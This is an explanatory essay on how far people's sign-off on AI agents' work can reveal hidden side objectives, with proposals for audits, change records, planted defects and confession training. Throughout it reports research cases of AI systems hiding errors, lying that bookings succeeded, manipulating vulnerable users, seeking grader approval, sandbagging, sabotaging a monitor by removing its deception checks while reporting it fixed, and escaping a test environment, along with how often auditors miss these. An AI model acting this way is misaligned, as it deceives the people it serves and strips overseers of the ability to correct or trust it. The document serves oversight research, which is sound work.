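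Suppose half of all attempts fail regardless of what the agent does. An agent that leaves errors visible produces an average value of 4, and the evaluator estimates it at 4. An agent that hides errors produces an average value of only 2.5, but the evaluator estimates it at 4.75. RLHF would therefore train the agent to hide errors.

Collecting more judgements would not fix this. Lang and colleagues assume that people usually prefer the outcome they think is better, and do so more reliably when the difference is large. If a and b are the estimated values of two outcomes, the evaluator prefers the first with probability

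1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

where β measures how consistent the evaluator is. With β at 1, the evaluator in the example would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one in about 82% of comparisons. Someone who knew what had happened would prefer it in about 5%. A million comparisons would only measure the 82% more precisely.

A more suspicious evaluator would help in this case. The agent no longer benefits from hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 40% chance of concealing a failure. But suspicion causes a different problem in another of Lang and colleagues' examples, where the log is normally silent when an installation succeeds. If the evaluator suspects that a silent agent has skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work.

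Lang and colleagues call hiding errors "deceptive inflation", because it makes people overestimate the agent's performance. They call the unwanted logs "overjustification", because the agent does worse work to stop people underestimating its performance. They prove that the agent must do at least one of these, compared with an ideal agent that does not look as good, if two conditions hold. What the evaluator sees must depend only on what happened, with no random noise, and RLHF must make the agent's behaviour look as good as possible but not actually as good as possible. The proof covers an idealised training process with unlimited data, so it shows which behaviours training encourages, but not to what extent a real model will adopt them.

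If two outcomes always look identical to the evaluator, a training system cannot learn from her judgements which is better, even with an exact model of what she sees and believes. If two payment companies look the same to the guesthouse owner, for example, rewarding her approval would not by itself teach an agent to favour one of them, but it would not remove an existing preference either.

### Treating easily misled users differently

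People also differ in how easily an agent can mislead them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that repeatedly trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot's developer had already trained it for safety, and language models played the users.

In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, act as if it had not tried yet, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This resembles the installer example, except that here training actually produced the deception.

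Another setting resembled therapy, with users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. Some of these users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and their background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

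This weakens the case for relying on many recipients, because if a model misbehaves only with people who will not object, the others never see the misbehavior. Reading conversations at random would not reliably find the problem either, because a sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of including none with the vulnerable 2%.

The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and offensive language than they had before training. Mixing in safety training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another AI model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

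The users were simulated, and their descriptions made the vulnerable ones easier to identify than real people might be. But the chatbot learned to distinguish the two groups because treating them differently earned better ratings, not because Williams and colleagues told it to look for vulnerable users.

### When a model works out what its grader wants

All of the behaviours above could develop without a model representing approval itself. A model can write programs that pass simple tests because training happened to reinforce writing programs of that kind. A more capable model might instead work out who or what will judge its work and aim for a favourable judgement.

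Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developer intends whenever the grader, the process that scores the work, rewards what the developer wants.

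To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents implying the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
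|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was very honest when it believed the grader valued honesty, so it would have looked trustworthy in an evaluation by such a grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's stylistic preferences more, although the strength of the trend varied.

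The o3 versions studied were intermediate ones without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The effect may also depend on the model or the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the result on the open model Olmo 3, which found no such effect. The o3 study also concerns grading in training and beliefs that researchers instilled, not customers' clicks. But Højmark and colleagues define a grader broadly enough to include a test or a system that monitors a deployed model, so a customer whose approval counted could also be a grader.

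Researchers are now trying to explain why training makes such traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures during training make a trait spread. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Working out what the recipient will check helps with both building a booking site and writing a tax summary, while a trick for making booking sites look finished helps only with the first. *Physics of RL* includes a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is varied enough.

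An agent that learned from thousands of customers with different jobs would get that sort of varied training. More variety normally helps stop a model from relying on a narrow trick, but it may not remove a strategy of pleasing whoever is judging. The Olmo result is a reason not to treat this outcome as inevitable.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences are known

A developer can reduce the reward an AI system gets for misleading people by asking for their judgement after they have seen the result. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant can only predict whether she will like the television it recommended, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Once she has the television, she knows whether it has the screen she wanted.

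Waiting for real consequences would slow training down and could expose people to harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them. After each conversation, an AI model predicted what the customer would buy and how the purchase would turn out, and an AI evaluator used that prediction to rate the assistant. Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as it does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. For example, if the assistant falsely claims that a television has an 8K screen, the simulated outcome still shows that it doesn't.

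The researchers then tested two versions of a shopping assistant with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about the products. They decided whether to buy, then rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
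|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The true value was −1 if the person bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If the product met the requirement, the true value was the lowest price at which they could have met it, divided by the price they paid.

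The two assistants received similar immediate ratings. Those ratings correlated significantly with the true value of people's decisions for the assistant trained on later feedback, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on later feedback therefore also made early approval more informative.

The products in this test were easy to judge in hindsight, because the researchers told buyers whether each one met a stated requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences may need more elaborate simulations. People can also react only to the consequences a simulation includes. If it shows the guesthouse owner a year of successful bookings but not what other payment companies charge, she will still approve the agent's choice.

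Actually delaying the rating has the same limitation, since a later rating still doesn't reflect anything that never reaches the owner or that harms only other people. An agent rewarded according to the later rating might also learn to postpone problems until after it.

### Misleading work and hidden side objectives

A model that has learned to hide errors does not necessarily have a hidden side objective. It may only be trying to complete the task and win approval, in which case the behaviour should fade if evaluators can see the errors and penalise them. An agent that steers business to a favoured payment company is different, because it would do so even when this earned no extra approval.

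A model that pursues its grader's approval in every task without telling the user arguably has an undisclosed aim. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek approval for its own sake or because approval protects another goal, for instance by preventing developers from changing it. In both cases the model behaves well while a grader is watching, but a model protecting another goal has no reason to continue once graders can no longer affect that goal.

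Most current misbehaviour seems less organised than that. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that write the expected test answers directly into their code or downplay problems to score well, but calls this misalignment still somewhat incoherent. An overseer who finds one such case should therefore not assume that the AI has a long-term plan.

Wen and colleagues tried a method that examines a model's internal activity for signs of deliberately flawed code. It scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had intentionally trained to sabotage programs. It did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. If a detector built for planted sabotage finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training has not produced misleading work.

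Misleading habits learned from approval training could still help hide a side objective that came from somewhere else. If the training makes an agent's work harder to read and its problems harder to notice, recipients will find fewer problems of every kind, including traces of that objective.

### Keeping some sign-offs out of training

Developers have good reasons to train on customers' approval. Williams and colleagues note that the feedback is free, helps tailor a system to its users, and fits the company's commercial interests. A developer could still set aside a random share of jobs and use the sign-offs on them only to measure how the system is doing, never to train it.

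This would protect against some errors. A reward model may have learned preferences that real customers do not share, and new sign-offs would reveal them, just as anyone could see that the unreadable summaries were bad.

Holding some sign-offs out of training would not protect against weaknesses that customers share. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, training used other people's judgements, so the evaluators' sign-offs were in effect held out. The evaluators still approved far more of the wrong answers after training than before. The researchers could detect the problem only because they also had answers established by people without a time limit.

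Held-out sign-offs are therefore most useful alongside a more thorough check of the same jobs. If approval rises from 80% to 90% over a year while the share of work that passes a full examination stays at 70%, training has probably made the work more convincing without making it better. The developer also has to keep the thorough check out of training, or the agent may learn to satisfy that too. But Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive, fully informed judgements into training to reduce deception, so a developer with few such judgements has to decide how many to use for improving the agent and how many for finding out whether it has improved.

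Approval can also act as a reward when no model is trained on it. A company that builds 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the most held-out approvals selects for whatever wins approval. A model that seeks its grader's approval may also behave differently if it can tell which jobs are tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a test and sided with the user because they thought the graders would reward that.

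A large developer could hold out perhaps 1% of sign-offs from training with little loss. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether a rising approval rate reflected better work or a quirk of the reward model. But the thorough check is more valuable than the held-out approvals.

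## How sign-off could be made more informative

A thorough check helps only if the people doing it can find what an AI is hiding. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether auditors could do this. Most of the auditors had far more to work with than a recipient does.

### What trained auditors can find

Anthropic's researchers spent months giving a version of Claude a hidden objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they invented 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and taught the model about these biases. They trained it to pursue high scores instead of what people wanted, and to conceal this when asked. Someone who wanted a cake recipe might have got one for chocolate cake and been happy with it.

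Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a sample of its training data. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective despite a lot of effort. Marks told VentureBeat that teams spend "a few days" on such audits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the training data.

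Even the fourth team was better placed than the guesthouse owner. Its members were researchers who were investigating the model and could question it as often as they liked, whereas she sees one website and has no reason to suspect anything.

Auditors have since done well against models that make little effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one researcher working with an AI auditor correctly classified three sabotaging models and two harmless ones within two hours. The AI auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

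Auditors have done much worse when somebody designed the models to mislead them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute over five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. Another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, raised the score to two out of five, still below the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

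AI auditors can repeat such tests many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI investigator solved the original 2025 problem in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to one country. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool.

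All of these auditors examined the model itself, whereas a recipient examines a piece of work. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues came closer to the recipient's position in a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*. A human expert carried out research projects, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws that changed the main conclusion. Twenty-five auditors spent up to 90 minutes on each project they reviewed. They had the final report, the code, a record of file changes and commands, and help from AI.

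In randomly chosen pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project drew more suspicion about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, auditors fully identified 17% of the planted flaws they encountered. The best-performing AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32%, even though, unlike the human auditors, it could not run experiments.

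At one threshold for suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. If those rates held elsewhere, a specialist's clearance would lower a 1% probability of sabotage to 0.71%. The sign-off in the example at the start, which used invented figures, lowered it to 0.84%. The saboteur in this study was an expert who already knew the honest result, so most AI agents would probably be easier to catch. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a specialist's check as conclusive.

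More data can sometimes make up for less access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated auditors with different resources. Extra queries helped more than access to the model's internals when auditors measured whether a model treated two groups differently, but access mattered more when they tried to tell whether a developer had swapped the model's real answers for others. Collecting more sign-offs gives an overseer more data but no more access, so it may not help detect a concealed aim.

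### Specific questions in place of general satisfaction

The easiest change is to ask the recipient something more specific than whether she is satisfied. This mainly helps her recognise a problem, because she knows what to look at. It also helps her report it, because her answer goes straight to the overseer.

The guesthouse owner could answer three questions in a few minutes: which company handles her card payments, what it charges, and whether she chose it. She doesn't need to suspect anything. The overseer can then compare her answers with those of other clients.

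Questions about facts are probably better than questions about motives. A recipient can look up a fee but usually not a motive. Most people who used the openly promotional chatbot in the e-book experiment reported no bias, even when asked directly. Some evidence also suggests that specific requests change what people do, since freelancers wrote safer code when researchers explicitly asked them to store passwords securely.

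Asking recipients specific questions at sign-off fails when nobody has thought of the right question. It may also increase false objections, because a person who has just answered a question about hidden fees is more likely to suspect them where there are none. If the questions are always the same, an agent trained on the answers could learn to behave well only on the points they cover. Choosing a few questions at random from a long list would make that harder and keep the form short enough for people to answer properly.

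### A record of changes that the AI did not write

A complete record of what the agent changed can contain evidence of a hidden side objective that is missing from the finished work, as long as the agent doesn't write the record.

In an audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the sabotaging models had to repair a crashing service that monitored the outputs of AI systems. It removed the patterns that the service used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was "now fixed" and that it had simplified the risk detector. The person who asked for the repair might well have seen the service start again and approved the work. Anyone who compared the report with the edits would have seen that the service no longer checked for those problems.

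For the guesthouse website, the hosting company could record every file the agent changed and every outside server the site contacted. The company that manages her domain could record changes to the mail settings. Together, these records would show guests' addresses going to a server abroad and the change that cut off her brother's mail. The agent must not be able to edit the records or turn off the recording, since OpenAI has found agents that weakened their own monitoring.

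The recipient won't read thousands of lines, so the record needs filtering. She could list beforehand what the job should involve, such as the website's files and the booking calendar. Software can then show her only the changes outside that list. If that leaves ten lines, a change to the domain's mail settings would stand out.

An AI could write the summary instead, but summaries can omit important findings. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But its overall summaries for two of the saboteurs omitted the sabotage because so many other transcripts contained minor misbehaviour. The human auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

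A record also shows what changed but not why, so the choice of payment company would look like an ordinary setting that the job required. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had detailed records and still missed most of the flaws. A record therefore helps only if somebody understands what it contains.

### A second confirmation after a period of use

Some traces of a side objective don't exist yet when the recipient signs off. The payment company's first monthly statement arrives weeks later, and the first refund may take longer. Asking the recipient again after a period of use gives these traces time to appear and gives her something to compare them with.

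Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of becoming visible in any given month. The recipient then has a 47% chance of seeing it within six months and a 72% chance within a year. Waiting longer does not help her detect side objectives that never affect her.

The evidence for delay, from the Bangladeshi survey and the shopping-assistant experiment, is about bugs and unsuitable products. Nobody seems to have tested whether a second confirmation exposes hidden aims in delivered work.

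A second confirmation should include a question that the owner has to open her statement to answer, such as "What did you pay in card fees last month?" Asking "Are you still happy with your website?" again is likely to get the same answer as the first time. The date should also be hard to predict, because an agent that knows the owner will check after 60 days could delay a problem until day 61.

Overseers should also avoid treating silence as approval. If 40 of 100 clients reply and 38 of them approve, the approval rate is 95% among those who replied, but the overseer has heard approval from only 38% of clients. Those who gave up on the software may be the least likely to answer. When something is wrong, delay also lets the harm continue, and other people may have changed the software by the time anyone investigates. The record of changes helps investigators tell which problems date from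 the original delivery.

### Specialist audits chosen at random

A specialist audit bypasses all four steps. A specialist can look for traces that never reach the recipient and compare them with other work. She reports directly to the overseer, who pays her to care about harm to outsiders as well as to the client.

The overseer should choose which jobs to audit at random, and only after the recipient has signed off, so that neither the agent nor the recipient knows in advance which jobs will be audited. The overseer can also use the audits to measure how reliable sign-off is, by counting how often approved work contains something a specialist can find.

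Suppose an agent completes 1,000 jobs and specialists audit 20 of them. Suppose also that each audit has a 17% chance of exposing a hidden aim if the job contains one, borrowing the rate at which the auditors in the sabotage study identified flaws. If the agent pursues the aim in every job, the chance that at least one audit exposes it is

1 − (1 − 0.17)²⁰

or about 98%. If the agent pursues it in only one job in a hundred, the chance falls to about 3%.

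Even the 98% is optimistic, because it assumes that different auditors miss different things. In the sabotage study, three to six people audited each project, and 16 of the 33 flaws were not identified, even partially, by anyone. False alarms are also a problem. If specialists wrongly flag 31% of honest jobs, 20 audits of honest work would produce about six false accusations. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of flags would be correct.

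The strength of a clean audit result also depends on how many hidden aims the auditors catch. If 300 random audits find nothing and the auditors never miss a hidden aim, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of jobs contain one. If the auditors catch only 17% of hidden aims, that limit rises to about 6%.

The results also depend on what auditors are allowed to see. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Even an honest audit may miss a great deal under those conditions.

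Recipients may also check less if they expect auditors to do it, as some of the Indonesian evidence suggests. Telling them that audits cover only a small share of jobs might limit this.

### Planting defects to measure the detection rate

An overseer can test how often sign-off fails by putting known, harmless faults into some deliveries and counting how many recipients object. Unlike random audits, this method doesn't depend on auditors finding the problems themselves.

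For example, a company that supplies AI agents could add a dummy tracking program to 50 websites. The program would collect nothing, but it would look as if it sent visitors' details to an unknown company. If 12 of the 50 recipients object, the estimate of d is 12/50, or 24%. A sample of 50 is small, so the supplier should also calculate a range. A common method, the Wilson interval, uses

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

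where p̂ is the estimate (0.24), n is the number of planted defects (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is roughly 14% to 37%. With 200 planted defects and the same 24% caught, the range would narrow to about 19% to 30%.

Even a range as wide as 14% to 37% for d, the share of deliveries with a hidden side objective that recipients object to, is useful. Suppose that 1% of deliveries contain a hidden side objective and that recipients object to 5% of the others. Sign-off would lower the probability that a delivery contains one from 1% to 0.91% if d is 14%, and to 0.67% if d is 37%. In either case, the supplier would know that sign-off is weak evidence without spending more to narrow the range.

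These figures may still overstate how often recipients catch aims an agent is deliberately concealing. People who plant defects choose ones they can think of, which may not be the ones recipients overlook. The programming study showed how much that choice matters. Shenoy and colleagues also found that auditors identified fewer flaws when the saboteur could choose which projects to attack, although they call this evidence suggestive.

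Planted aims inside models have a similar weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow extra training changes a small part of a model in ways researchers can interpret, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a new method that worked on all seven AuditBench models it was tried on, but the researchers had first excluded six others that did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough.

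A supplier could get a more realistic estimate of how often recipients catch defects by paying skilled people to try to design ones that recipients will miss. The estimate could also be too low, since a recipient who notices a harmless oddity may not mention it.

Recipients spend time investigating planted defects, and they may trust the supplier less afterwards. Somebody must remove every defect that recipients miss before it causes trouble, so the safest place to plant one is a test copy that no customer can reach. Recipients should agree to the scheme beforehand, but those who know about it may look harder than usual, which raises the estimate of how many defects they normally catch. If only one delivery in 20 contains a planted defect, 50 defects require 1,000 deliveries, which is feasible for a supplier or regulator but not for a guesthouse. The supplier also has to keep the results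 out of training, or the agent may learn how to get faults past its clients.

### Training models to disclose hidden aims

Another approach is to train the AI to answer honestly and ask it about any side objectives. If this worked, the AI would supply the trace and explain what it meant.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples. In each, the model answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. The examples did not mention hidden objectives.

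The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions to pursue a second objective and keep it confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, even though this cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals beyond helping the user.

Answers received a score from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed objectives and false admissions. The original model denied everything and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. The trained model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objectives, depending on the task.

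A score of 0.98 could mean, for example, that 97% of agents with a hidden objective admitted it and 1% of the others falsely claimed to have one. If the probability of a hidden objective started at 1%, a denial would then lower it to about 0.03%. That would be far stronger evidence than any sign-off discussed so far.

The main uncertainty is whether this result applies to aims that nobody wrote into the instructions, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. The model in these tests could reread its secret objective when the researchers questioned it, but a model that acquired an aim during training may be unable to detect or describe it. The training that Li and colleagues used also did not stop the model from pursuing its secret objectives, so an overseer would have to ask about them after every job.

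Research on detecting aims instilled by training has had mixed results. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an existing tool that makes models describe their own trained behaviour. Its success rate ranged from almost perfect to zero. Where it failed, the models usually described a behaviour they didn't have. Their new tool detected all seven behaviours they tried, but building it requires the model and the data that instilled the behaviour, which developers have and recipients usually don't. Researchers also chose these behaviours, so the tests do not show how well the tool would find an aim that arose by accident.

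OpenAI is trying a broader method, in which a model writes a "confession" after its main answer. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the confession only for honesty, and an admission does not reduce the reward for the main answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a model that learned to fool a weak grader by writing false word counts beside its sentences. The same grader judged the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of these failures.

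Their explanation is that admitting a fault is easier than inventing a convincing denial. This is plausible when the model knows what it did, but they found that models were more likely to confess inaccurately when genuinely confused. They also warn that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask about.

An overseer would have difficulty checking an AI's denial that it pursued a side objective. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained AI systems to recognise lies by other models, but the trained systems did little better than untrained ones on unfamiliar kinds of lie. It is therefore reasonable to act on an admission, but not to skip other checks because of a denial.

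How people question the model also matters. Li and colleagues got better results by making the model choose between two written statements than by asking an open question. Questions about hidden goals worked better than questions about harm, partly because a hidden goal can lead to something that is not obviously harmful, such as an expensive flight.

### An arrangement for a small firm

Suppose a heating-repair firm with eight employees hires an AI agent to write a program that books visits, takes card payments and sends invoices. The firm cannot afford its own auditor, so the agent's supplier pays for some of the checks and spreads the cost across all its clients.

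| When | Who checks | What they check | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The owner | Lists the accounts and data the agent may use, and asks it for prices from two rivals whenever it picks an outside company | Expensive choices |
| During the work | The hosting company | Automatically records changed files, account settings and outside connections | Data leaving the firm, changes outside the job |
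| At delivery | The office manager | Tests a booking, a refund and a cancelled invoice, and reads the list of changes outside the job | Ordinary defects, visible side effects |
| At delivery | The supplier | Asks the agent about undisclosed goals and keeps its answers | Aims the agent can describe |
| On a random date two to four months later | The bookkeeper | Compares invoices with bank payments, and card fees with the rivals' prices | Missing money, high fees |
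| After sign-off, for one job in 50 | An independent programmer | Examines the code, the records and the agent's choices for other clients | Concealed functions, repeated favouritism, harm to outsiders |

If an audit costs $1,500, auditing one job in 50 adds $30 to the average job. The firm's own checks might take its staff half a day in total. Both figures are invented, but a firm would probably abandon a much more expensive or time-consuming arrangement as soon as it got busy.

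Suppose the agent has sent customers' addresses to a company that sells boilers. The office manager's tests would all pass, because the program works. The hosting company's record would list a connection to an unfamiliar server, and she could ask what it was for. If the agent gave a believable answer, she might stop asking, and the addresses would keep going out unless the job was chosen for an audit.

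Suppose the agent also reserves every early collection slot at a local parts depot and cancels the unused ones at the last minute. The firm's engineers always get their parts on time, so nobody at the firm has much reason to object. The reservations would appear in the record, but the people most likely to complain work for other repair firms. The depot would need a way to report the pattern to the supplier, and an auditor who looked beyond the client's interests might also spot it.

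Of the problems, the card fees are the easiest to see but the hardest to interpret. Even if the owner decides that switching isn't worth the trouble, the supplier should get the bookkeeper's figures to compare with other clients' fees. If the payment company pays the supplier for referrals, the supplier has a reason not to investigate, so the independent programmer should get the figures too.
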